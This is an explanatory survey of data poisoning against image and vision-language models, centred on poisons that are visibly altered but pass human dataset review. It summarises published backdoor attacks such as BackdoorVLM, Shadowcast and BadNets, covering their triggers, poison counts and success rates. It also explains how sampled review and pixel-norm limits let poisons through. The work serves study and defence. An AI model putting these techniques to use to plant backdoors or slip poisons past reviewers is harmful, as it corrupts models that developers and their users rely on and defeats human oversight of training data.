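# Image poisons that are visible but unsuspicious to human reviewers

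## Poisoned training images and the people who review them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training examples. The attacker alters or chooses some of these examples, called *poisons*, so that a model someone else trains on them in good faith behaves as the attacker wants. Image models are vulnerable because their training pictures can come from outsiders. Conventional computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, but *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that dataset builders collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. According to *ProjLens* (2026), companies that offer vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text, often rely on web crawling or third-party labelling to get enough data.

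Some poisoned images escape notice because the alteration is too faint to see. Others are visibly altered but still pass review because they look ordinary, like a face in sunglasses or a photograph with a warm colour cast. How the visible kind works, and how well, depends on what the model learns from the poison and what the reviewer is shown.

Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) nevertheless lists a few documented cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, and mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case involving pictures, in which extremists tried to poison Google's image search by submitting images of portable ovens on wheels, falsely tagged as Jewish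 baby strollers.

### How a model learns from a poison

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer questions about photographs using 20,000 clean examples, and an attacker adds 200 poisoned ones. The same faint cartoon covers the whole of each poisoned photograph, and the answer is always the same one-sentence polite refusal. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each example's answer more probable given the picture and the question. The cartoon is the only thing the 200 photographs and questions have in common, and it doesn't appear in the clean examples. The model can therefore fit the poisoned examples by associating the cartoon with the refusal, without getting the clean ones wrong.

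*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, reports this experiment. Its fine-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, gave the refusal for 97.3% of test pictures with the cartoon and for none without it. A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. The model kept its ordinary skill, scoring 75.1 on a standard question-answering test, compared with 76.7 before fine-tuning. A model from the same experiment that had failed to learn the backdoor scored 75.3, so the small loss came almost entirely from the fine-tuning. A developer who checked accuracy on clean pictures would have found nothing wrong.

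The failed backdoor used a small patch of visual noise in place of the cartoon. Its *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, was zero with 200 poisons and 99.3% with about 1,000. Success also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, the cartoon reached only 64.3% with 200 poisons. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that models learn a change more easily when it covers a large area. If that is right, an attacker with few poisons has reason to alter much of the picture, and must then keep the alteration either very faint or very ordinary.

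Image classification studies define the attack success rate a little more strictly. They count only test images from outside the attacker's chosen class, since the model would correctly assign images from that class without any trigger.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that is poisoned, about 1% in the example. The rate can be much higher within one class than across the whole dataset. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system with around 50 poisons in a collection of about 600,000 images, less than one in ten thousand, and reached an attack success rate above 90%. But the collection covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 pictures each on average, and the attackers labeled all their poisons as one person. A reviewer looking through that person's pictures would have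 seen a poison in about one of every ten.

### Labels, answers and whether they fit

In the face-recognition case, each training example is a picture and a label from a fixed list. Vision-language models learn from richer examples. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name, in which each example consists of an image, an instruction and an answer. In one example, the image is a photograph of people packing luggage into a car in an underground garage. The instruction is a question about what type of vehicle the image features, and the answer is a black sport utility vehicle.

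During training the model receives the image and the instruction and has to predict the answer piece by piece. The probability it gives to the whole answer is a product:

p(answer | image, instruction) = p(first word | image, instruction) × p(second word | image, instruction, first word) × …

Training increases this product. (Strictly, the units are word fragments.) The image and the instruction are given, so only errors in the answer count. The answer therefore has the same role as the label in a classifier, and whoever writes it decides what the model learns to say about the picture. It differs from a label in a way that matters to a reviewer, because a paragraph can be right in nine details and wrong in the tenth, whereas "bird" is either right or wrong for a given photograph.

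A *mislabelled poison* has a label or text that does not fit its image, while a *clean-label poison* has one that does. The refusals in the example above are mislabelled poisons, since an apology for being unable to help does not answer a simple question about a photograph. NIST calls a poison clean-label when the attacker does not control the labels, for example because a separate party assigns them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, require only that the example appear correctly labelled to a human. Their definition is the useful one for studying reviewers, who see the image and its label or text but not how the pair was produced.

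Attackers have a good reason to prefer wrong labels. When Turner and colleagues put a small corner pattern on pictures that kept their correct labels, the backdoor mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the pictures in the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A model that can recognise a bird by its shape doesn't need to rely on a mark in the corner. They got round this by first distorting the pictures slightly, so that the model found them hard to classify but people still saw the right object. With 75 of these poisoned pictures, the success rate passed 50% for half the classes. Attackers can therefore use correct labels, but they need another way to make the model learn the trigger.

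### Adversarial examples

Much of what researchers know about natural-looking changes to images comes from work on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to make an already trained model err. These exploit a weakness the model already has, whereas poisoning creates one by tampering with the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a trigger in the training data and later presenting it to the trained model.

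Earlier researchers had made glasses that fooled face-recognition systems, but those were adversarial examples, and each wearer needed a specially crafted pair. Chen and colleagues used pictures of ordinary glasses from the internet. Their model had learned to associate the glasses with a target person, so different people could wear the same pair and be identified as that person.

If people accept a recoloured photograph as real, that finding holds whether the photograph is used to attack a trained model or to poison a training set. The success rates of adversarial examples do not carry over to poisons in the same way, because a change that fools a trained model may be a poor trigger, and a good trigger need not fool a model that was not trained on it. People who review poisons also see each picture's label, while people who judge adversarial examples usually see only the picture.

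### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer considered here sees a training example once, without the original picture, and accepts or rejects it. This is idealised but fairly close to practice. *FineVision* (2025), a large collection for visual instruction tuning, combined more than 200 public datasets. Software did most of the work, while reviewers audited samples and asked for fixes. For *FineGen* (2026), a dataset of image descriptions, experts inspected 11,423 pieces of text from a random sample. They looked for descriptions of things absent from the picture, deliberately false captions that had turned out true or senseless, and wrong labels. They found faults in 377 pieces, or 3.3%.

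Those instructions cover whether the text fits the picture, not whether someone has altered the picture, so a reviewer who follows them will pass a strange-looking photograph that has an accurate caption. If honest data already contains three faults in a hundred, a reviewer who sees one more mismatched pair will probably put it down to carelessness. Humans may never have checked the honest answers either. For example, Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write their 158,000 examples from captions and object positions, without access to the images.

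Reviewing only a sample also helps the attacker. A reviewer who draws 200 examples at random from the 20,200 in the opening example will see two poisons on average, and will see none about one time in seven. A reviewer who draws 1,000 from the face collection of Chen and colleagues will miss all 50 poisons more than nine times in ten.

Reviewers are more likely to find mislabelled poisons when software selects the images they check. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such poisons among 50,000 small photographs, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted ones, and ranked the whole set by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. The 300 worst matches contained about 20 poisons, whereas a random 300 would have contained fewer than one on average. A wrong label therefore makes a poison more likely to reach a reviewer and gives the reviewer a reason to reject it.

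### Two ways past the reviewer

An attacker who expects reviewers to inspect the images can make a change too small to see, or a visible change that a reviewer would expect to find in a real photograph. Researchers usually measure the first kind of change by how much the pixel values differ from the original, and set a limit on that difference. They have no such measure for the second kind, because whether it looks suspicious depends on what the reviewer thinks a picture of that kind should look like.

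Chen and colleagues tested both subtle and conspicuous poisons in 2017. In one attack, they blended a pattern into face photographs so weakly that it was hard to notice. In another, they added fully visible glasses to the faces, mainly because an attacker can wear glasses in front of a camera but not a blended pattern. They then combined the two methods by blending purple sunglasses faintly into the training pictures and showing them at full strength in the test pictures. With 57 poisons, the attack success rate was above 90%. A reviewer of the training data may therefore see a much weaker version of the trigger than the attacker later uses. Subtle poisons are still used against vision-language models. In *CBV* (2026), the attacker can only publish a poisoned dataset, and the poisons must stay visually similar to clean images.

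*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes the best-known early backdoor, first tested it on handwritten digits, adding a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner and changing the label. The poisoned model misread more than 99% of the marked digits as planned, while its error on clean ones was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an unpoisoned model. The attack did not have to fool a reviewer. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, the firm poisons the data itself, and the customer checks only the accuracy of the finished model.

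The same method fares badly once someone looks at the data. Turner and colleagues applied it to colour photographs, with a black-and-white patch three pixels wide in the corner and "bird" as the false label. The attack was very effective, needing only about 75 poisons among 50,000 images. But the patch fails on the first route because it is easy to see, and on the second because nothing in a photograph of an animal or a vehicle explains a chequered square in the corner. Cinà and colleagues add that repeating the same pattern across many images can itself raise suspicion. Most of the poisoned images labelled "bird" also plainly show something else.

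Gu and colleagues came closer to an ordinary-looking trigger in their other experiment, on American road signs. They added a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower to stop signs, each about the size of a sticky note, and relabelled the signs as speed limits. The three models classified between 90% and 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. One of them also classified a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office, with a yellow note stuck to it, as a speed limit with 95% confidence. People do put stickers on road signs, so a reviewer might well have accepted the flower, but would have found the "speed limit" label on a stop sign much harder to accept.

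## What makes an image unsuspicious rather than unchanged

An altered image is *indistinguishable* from its original if people who compare the two cannot tell them apart. It is *unsuspicious* if a reviewer who sees it without the original accepts it as a genuine example. Indistinguishability is a relation between two images, and Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, write it as one:

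d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*

Here d\* is how different the images x and x′ look to people, and ε\* is the threshold below which people see no difference. This threshold may vary from image to image. d\* can't be measured without the original x, so unsuspiciousness has to be defined by some other standard.

### Five constraints on an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished unsuspicious images from unchanged ones in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which criticised work on adversarial examples. Most papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers face this restriction, and described five constraints that an attacker might face.

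| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Is there an original? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given image, with changes that no person can detect | Yes | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given image, with any changes that keep its content (a picture of one person must still clearly show that person) | Yes | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Any input that looks real to a person | No | Getting a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
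| Content-constrained | Any input with the required kind of content, such as a cat, but not a particular cat | No | Spam e-mail |
| Unconstrained | Anything | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The pirated stream of the boxing match doesn't need to look like the original. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers tolerate this because they want to see the fight. The guards in the face-recognition example are less forgiving. They make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour, but they don't know what the banned people look like. A disguise that looks like a real face will therefore get past them even if it looks nothing like the person wearing it. A dataset reviewer is in much the same position, judging an image without having seen the original.

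Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, but found no compelling example. They accepted that subtlety often helps, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different image. They also noted that whether people notice a difference depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for one.

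Their 2018 search concerned attacks on trained models, not poisoning, but the argument seems at least as strong for poisons. A reviewer of photographs from the web has no originals to compare them with, and a developer who had the originals could train on those instead. The most likely exception is a poisoned copy of a well-known public dataset, because anyone can download the official version. Even then, software can compare the two copies pixel by pixel and find changes that no person would see.

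### From unambiguous to believable

When an attack can change pixels only slightly, researchers know the right label without asking anyone, because a barely altered photo of a bird still shows a bird. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) removes that limit. It proposes a contest in which a defender's model must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer, and attackers may submit any image. An attack succeeds if, for example, every human judge agrees that the image unambiguously shows a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle". People have to supply the true label because the image need not resemble, or even come from, an original with a known label.

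These judges decide only what an image shows. A photograph of a bird with a chequered square in the corner is unambiguously a bird, so it could win the contest and still look very odd to someone checking a dataset. Brown and colleagues imposed what Gilmer and colleagues call a content constraint; they did not require the image to look real.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later competition in which attackers were meant to make large, visible changes that do not disturb how people normally see the image. In the final round, however, judges graded each altered image beside its original and gave the top grade for quality to images that basically matched it. This gave entrants a reason to make faint changes instead, and the winning team looked for the smallest pixel change that would fool the models.

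Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, removed the side-by-side comparison and turned the informal idea into a definition that researchers can test. The definition starts with an image x from a source collection. The image has exactly one correct label, and the model f gets it right. The attacker applies a transformation that no limit on pixel distance describes, and obtains x′. This is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions, the first of which is *semantic preservation*:

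argmax P_H(y | x) = argmax P_H(y | x′)

P_H(y | x) is the probability that a person gives the label y to the image x, and argmax picks the most probable label. In other words, the label that people most often choose must stay the same. This is milder than the unanimous verdict that Brown and colleagues wanted. Next comes *attack success*:

f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′)

The model must disagree with people about the altered image. The assumptions about x prevent cheating at this point. If the model had already misread x, the attacker could claim success without changing anything. If x had two correct labels, the attacker could push the model from one to the other and call the result an error. The last condition is *Δ-imperceptibility*:

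|E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ

People rate each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Altered images count as unsuspicious if their average rating differs from that of genuine images by no more than a tolerance, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2. All six attacks they tried exceeded it.

"Imperceptibility" is a slightly misleading name for this condition, because participants report how suspicious an image looks. They rate one image at a time and may never see the original of an altered one, so a change that is obvious in a side-by-side comparison can still meet the condition. Participants are also more suspicious than most dataset reviewers, since the researchers first explain common ways of modifying images and then ask them to look for signs of modification.

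The condition does not fit a reviewer's task perfectly. A set of altered images fails if people find it clearly *more* convincing than the genuine ones, although this would hardly matter to an attacker. Because the condition compares averages, a set can also pass with a few glaring fakes among many good ones, even though one glaring fake may be enough to make a reviewer search for others. The definition also leaves out images made from scratch, because its conditions refer to an original, but an attacker can poison a dataset with a newly taken or generated picture. Researchers can still use the ratings in that case by comparing the new pictures with genuine ones from the same collection.

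### Why the dataset is the standard

Fazlija and colleagues compare altered images with the collection they came from, not with an ideal photograph. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers. Many of its pictures are old, with low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts that people now find odd, so an altered picture with the same flaws fits in. The same approach works for collections that aren't photorealistic, such as drawings or virtual-reality graphics.

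In the six studies, genuine ImageNet photographs received average ratings between 0.587 and 1.029 on a scale that goes up to 2, so a standard close to "definitely real" would have rejected them along with the altered images. The lowest average came from the study with the most convincing fakes, probably because participants who could not easily spot the altered pictures began to doubt the genuine ones. A fixed pass mark would therefore have been stricter in some studies than in others. Measuring the gap between altered and genuine images at least allows for how suspicious the participants were.

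Whether an image looks suspicious to a reviewer of training data depends on the other images in the dataset. A blurred snapshot with the date printed in the corner is ordinary in a collection from family albums but strange among studio photographs of shoes.

### Three tests for a poison

Poisons need somewhat different conditions. A poison doesn't have to fool a trained model, so attack success is not a condition, but the label or text matters, and so does the rest of the batch. A reviewer can therefore ask three separate questions: does the picture look genuine, does the text fit it, and could the batch have come together by chance?

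Researchers often use the word "stealth" for different properties. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some papers used "stealthiness" for poisons that are hard to detect and others for poisoning only a small share of the data. They separate two properties of the poisoned data itself: whether a human labeller would call each label correct, and whether the data escapes detection by software or human review. The same distinction applies to images. Turner and colleagues made poisons with fitting labels, but the pattern in the corner still looked unnatural, so they had to make it fainter.

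Unlike the other two tests, the batch test can't be applied to a single example. The reviewer has to look at many examples and judge whether what they share could be a coincidence. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed how hard this is in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The model they trained on these pictures was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But people do photograph cats in hats, and models learn similar associations from data nobody has tampered with. They cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a model trained on such data more likely to answer "deer".

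They conclude that without assumptions about what clean data looks like, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. To apply the batch test, a reviewer therefore needs some idea of how often cats wear hats in the collection. Software can help count, but it needs the same kind of assumption.

### Hard cases

An image can be unsuspicious without being indistinguishable from its original. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a dog in front of a white wall and turns the wall pale green. Anyone who compared the two versions would see the change at once, but the green wall looks normal on its own because walls come in many colours. Fazlija and colleagues use walls as an example of this, and contrast them with people and the sky, which look right in only a few colours. The text paired with the image could still reveal the change if it mentions the white wall, but not if it only says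 "dog".

Whether a reflection looks suspicious depends on the rest of the picture. The pale shape of a street lamp across a photograph of cakes suggests that the photographer took it through the shop window from outside. The same shape across a bird in an open field has no such explanation, even if the attacker changed the same number of pixels by the same amount. The collection matters too, since a reflection that looks normal among holiday photos would look careless in a sales catalogue.

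An unedited photograph of a dog with a flower has no separate original, so we learn nothing by asking whether it is indistinguishable from one. It passes the picture test in any collection of ordinary photographs, and it passes the text test if it is labelled "dog" but not if it is labelled "cat". In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) built mislabelled poisons. They searched public collections for photographs that already contained a possible trigger next to some other object, then changed the labels. In their example, every table with a pencil on it is relabelled "chair". Because the photographs are unedited, a reviewer could object only to the label.

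An invisibly altered picture looks as genuine as its original, so a reviewer who would accept the original picture would accept the altered one too. But the reviewer may still reject the training example if its caption describes something else. According to *CBV*, earlier attacks with invisible triggers remained relatively easy to detect because their labels did not match the images.

A fitting caption can make a poisoned image unsuspicious. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) invisibly altered photographs of Joe Biden so that the part of a vision-language model that processes images represented them much like photographs of Donald Trump. The captions truthfully named Biden, so a reviewer would have seen an ordinary photograph with an accurate caption. Training on these pairs taught the model to connect text about Biden with image representations like those of Trump, and it later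 mistook Trump for Biden. As few as 50 poisoned samples were enough for attacks of this kind.

Xu and colleagues call these poisons clean-label, but *CBV* rejects the term because the attacker writes new captions instead of keeping the photographs' original ones. The poisons are clean-label by Turner and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the text look right to a person.

The captions could still look odd as a group. In another attack, Xu and colleagues wanted a model to describe junk food as healthy, so they paired pictures of nutritious meals with captions that all stressed how healthy the food was. Each caption suits its picture, but someone who read fifty in a row might wonder why they all make the same point.

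Suppose a dataset contains two hundred believable photographs of dogs, each correctly labelled and each with the same kind of red poppy in it. A reviewer would have no reason to reject any one of them on its own. Seen together, they would look contrived in most collections, though perhaps not in one of pets in gardens. Poppies that appeared with the dogs and never with the cats would be a stronger sign of poisoning. But the reviewer has to see enough of these photographs to notice a pattern, and a small random sample may contain only one or two.

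## Why a limit on pixel change misses visible poisons

A reviewer who looks at a photograph of a dog with a poppy cannot know how many pixels an attacker changed, if any. Yet research on stealthy image changes relies mostly on measures of pixel change. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes these measures as the de facto standard and, for images, as a stand-in for human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used such a measure in attacks, each with more than 100 citations. Half of the 27 used it because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that it matched human perception.

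### Norms and budgets

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these values. On the scale used here, each value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full strength). Subtracting the original picture x from the altered picture x′ gives the change, δ = x′ − x, and a *norm* expresses the size of that change as a single number. The two most common norms are:

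L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L∞ is the largest change to any one value, however many others change. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 150,528 dimensions, so it grows with both the size of the changes and their number. Both are p-norms, which raise the size of each change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes, is also a p-norm, and L0, which counts the changed values, is included by convention.

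A *budget* is the largest norm an attacker's change may have. All the images within the budget form a *norm ball* around the original. A common L∞ budget is 8/255. Image files usually store values in steps of 1/255, so each value can move up or down by up to eight steps. L2 budgets depend on image size, because the same typical change per value gives an L2 norm seven times as large on a 224-pixel square as on a 32-pixel thumbnail. Laidlaw and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1 for thumbnails and budgets of up to about 9.4 for ImageNet photographs.

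The L∞ limit was based on the precision of digital devices rather than on human eyesight. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces it to these devices not registering changes smaller than a certain step, and calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary. A budget of eight steps is well above what this reasoning justifies.

### The argument for a limit

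Researchers who use a budget to define stealth rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. A reviewer rejects an image only on noticing a change.
2. People notice a change only above a certain pixel distance.
3. So an attacker must stay below that distance.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If both premises are true, an attacker who stays below the distance is safe, but one who goes above it may be safe too. The attacker must stay below it only if people also notice every change above the distance and reject every image in which they notice one.

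*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the usual reason for thinking that an attack fails once people notice it. If airport staff recognise that someone is wearing a disguise to fool a camera, they can detain the person. In this example, the staff have recognised an attack, which takes more than noticing an unusual pair of glasses.

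### Four changes to one photograph

The norm of a change is a poor guide to whether a reviewer would object to it. If a change affects m values and its typical (root-mean-square) size is r, its L2 norm is r × √m. A 224-pixel square color image has 150,528 values, so moving every value by 8/255 gives a norm of 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2. An object covering 5% of the image affects about 7,526 values, and a typical change of 0.3 gives 0.3 × √7,526, or about 26, more than twice as much.

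| Change | L∞ | L2 | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.03 | 12.2 | A barely lighter picture, or faint grain |
| Every value rises by 20/255 | 0.08 | 30.4 | A slightly longer exposure |
| An object covers 5% of the area | 0.3 or more | 26.0 | Sunglasses, a poppy or a chequered square |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.7 | A speck of dust |

The brightened photograph has the largest L2 of the four, but few reviewers would object to it because photographs often vary in brightness. The white pixel has the smallest L2 and the largest possible L∞. Many people would miss it, yet Gu and colleagues made a working trigger from a single bright pixel on handwritten digits.

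An added object is the hardest case for a norm. A poppy and a chequered square that each cover five per cent of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels, can change it by exactly the same amount in L∞ and L2. A reviewer may well accept the poppy and reject the square.

Choosing a different budget does not solve the problem. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the first change, so it rules out the harmless-looking brightening. An L2 budget large enough to allow the brightening would also allow the object, whether it was a poppy or a chequered square.

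Moving the camera slightly can produce an even larger norm. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of slightly shifted or rotated thumbnails that still look much like the originals. Almost every value changed, and the L2 norm was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43 for a picture of that size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip after noise, motion blur and a change of saturation, each with an L∞ norm of 240/255, which is close to the maximum. The pictures still plainly show a rose hip.

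### Whether people notice at a fixed distance

Three studies tested whether pixel distance predicts what people see. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people, recruited online, to choose the right label for small pictures from a list of ten. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead both people and a classifier. The two altered sets stayed within similar limits on pixel change.

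For the L0 test, one of the researchers edited handwritten digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. Participants correctly labelled 95% of the untouched digits and 97% of the ordinary adversarial examples, but only 3% of the hand-edited digits, since a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another.

The other two tests used thumbnails of animals and vehicles. At an L2 distance of 6, people's accuracy was 89% for ordinary adversarial examples and 57% for those meant to mislead people, compared with 93% for unaltered pictures. At an L∞ distance of 0.1, the figures were 79% and 36%, compared with 91%. These limits are loose, since 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 on a thumbnail corresponds to 42 on a 224-pixel square. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might keep people from being misled, but note that some attacks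 on the classifier might then fail too. Their result shows that the limits also allow pictures that people see very differently, but not that published adversarial examples are easy to see.

Object recognition is a coarse test of perception, because people notice many changes long before they mistake a cat for a dog. Sen and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which a change first becomes visible. They altered three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat) in ten ways each. Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen an alteration one step at a time, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could return to the original at any time. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks.

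The L2 distance at which people noticed a change varied with the type of alteration, even on the same photograph. On the macaw, the median was about 4.1 for a pattern designed to fool a classifier and 17.3 for an alteration that moved every value towards mid-grey. The L∞ distance varied too. On the cat, people noticed a change at a median of 35 steps when it covered a rectangle of 96 pixels, and at 12 steps when it covered a square of about 10,000 pixels.

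One comparison rules out every p-norm at once. If an alteration changes s values by a steps each, its p-norm is

a × s^(1/p)

An Lp norm depends on how many pixel values change and by how much, but not on where they are in the image. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. Participants noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 steps and those around the eyes at 37. No choice of p can explain that gap, which arises because people look more closely at eyes than at random patches of fur.

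In a photograph of a panda, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps, but needed 9.5 steps when the same kind of change covered the entire photograph. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. A colour cast or other change to a whole picture has no such edge, so it may be harder to see even though it affects many more pixels. Of the measures they tried, the p-norm with p = 3 came closest to matching people, but it still varied considerably from one alteration to another.

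The study's three photographs are too few to show how much the threshold varies across ordinary pictures, but they are enough to refute the claim that one norm works for all of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested more images, in conditions closer to a quick glance. They showed online workers an ImageNet photograph and an altered or identical copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called 4% of identical pairs different, compared with 7% of pairs altered at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. Changes at the smallest budget were therefore close to invisible, but those at the usual one were not. At an L2 budget of about 9.4, workers saw a difference in 51% of pairs.

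### Why noticing is not rejecting

Even a threshold that perfectly predicted when people notice a change would not predict which images a reviewer rejects, because a dataset reviewer usually has not seen the original. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an attack that shifts a picture's colours. At its strongest setting, workers saw a difference in 75% of pairs, making it the most visible attack in the study, but they had just seen the original colours.

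None of the three studies asked people whether a picture looked genuine. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original picture. Sharif and colleagues note that in some situations, such as airport screening, what matters is whether an attack is inconspicuous, and leave that question to later research.

Reviewers also reject images for reasons unrelated to pixel change. If an attacker relabels an unedited photograph of a table as "chair", the norm of the pixel change is zero, but an attentive reviewer would still reject the image. Noticing a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reviewer to reject an image.

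In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) goes further and argues that attackers don't need to escape notice at all, because nobody can inspect every picture submitted to a large-scale system and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. This is persuasive for trained models that answer millions of requests, but less so for training data, which stays in one place and which a developer can check before using it. Still, when reviewers check only a sample of the data, they don't see most of the poisons, whatever those look like.

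Visible objects are also hard to describe with a simple formula. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers among attacks that are difficult to specify mathematically. A formula can limit the area of the glasses and how far their colour differs from the skin beneath, but neither limit accounts for people commonly wearing glasses.

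### Other measures that need the original

Researchers have long known that pixel norms fit human vision poorly, and they have developed other measures of similarity. The oldest, the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* or PSNR, is really L2 on another scale. For a picture with n values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(n / L2²)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The white pixel in the table scores about 47, the full 8/255 change about 30, the object 23.5, and the brightening 22. The brightened photograph therefore has the worst PSNR of the four.

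The *structural similarity index*, or SSIM, compares small regions of two pictures for brightness, contrast and local structure. Identical pictures score 1. Sharif and colleagues found that a thumbnail of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly transformed copy. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face in it, but 0.87 against a noisy copy. That ranking is backwards for anyone worried about edited facts, because the face swap changes the person's identity and the noise doesn't.

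*Learned perceptual image patch similarity*, or LPIPS, uses a neural network. The network processes both pictures, and LPIPS measures how far apart its internal responses are:

LPIPS(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's responses to x, taken from several layers and rescaled, and the double bars mean the L2 norm. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between an attack's average LPIPS distance and how often workers noticed it. Sen and colleagues got a worse result with a simpler measure based only on a network's last hidden layer. For just noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a pattern designed to fool that network. The two results are compatible, because LPIPS uses several layers and a correlation between averages doesn't show differences between individual pictures.

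Attackers can also target the measures themselves. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases in which everyone asked had agreed on which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference. They could reverse the ranking given by every measure they tested, including LPIPS, with changes too small for people to notice. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) addresses this weakness by training CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to resist such changes and then building measures from it.

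A more robust measure would still not show whether a poison looks suspicious, because PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, like d\*, all compare an image with an original. An unedited photograph of a dog with a poppy gets a perfect score when compared with itself, and comparing it with another photograph of a dog does not measure whether the poppy looks natural.

Muthukumar and colleagues change the question from how different two pictures look to whether the correct label still applies. Their measure, *projected displacement*, uses training images from other classes to find the directions in which a picture would have to change to become something else. For a change δ to a picture x, it is

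d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u)

Each u is a direction from x towards an image of another class, δ · u is how far the change goes in that direction, and g(x, u) is half the distance to that image. A score of 1 means x has moved halfway towards an image of another class. Blur and noise mostly move x in other directions, so they score low even when their L∞ is large.

This separates harmless from label-changing alterations much better than L∞ does and doesn't require a model of human vision, but it still measures the change from an original. Muthukumar and colleagues also count chequered cut-outs as safe because the object stays recognisable. That makes sense for testing a classifier, but a dataset reviewer could easily find the same picture suspicious.

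Ghildyal and Liu distinguish *full-reference* measures, which compare two pictures, from *no-reference* measures, which score the quality of a single picture without needing an original. A quality score doesn't measure plausibility, so a sharp photograph with an impossible reflection could score higher than a genuine but blurred family snapshot. Fazlija and colleagues also compared automatic measures with people's ratings.

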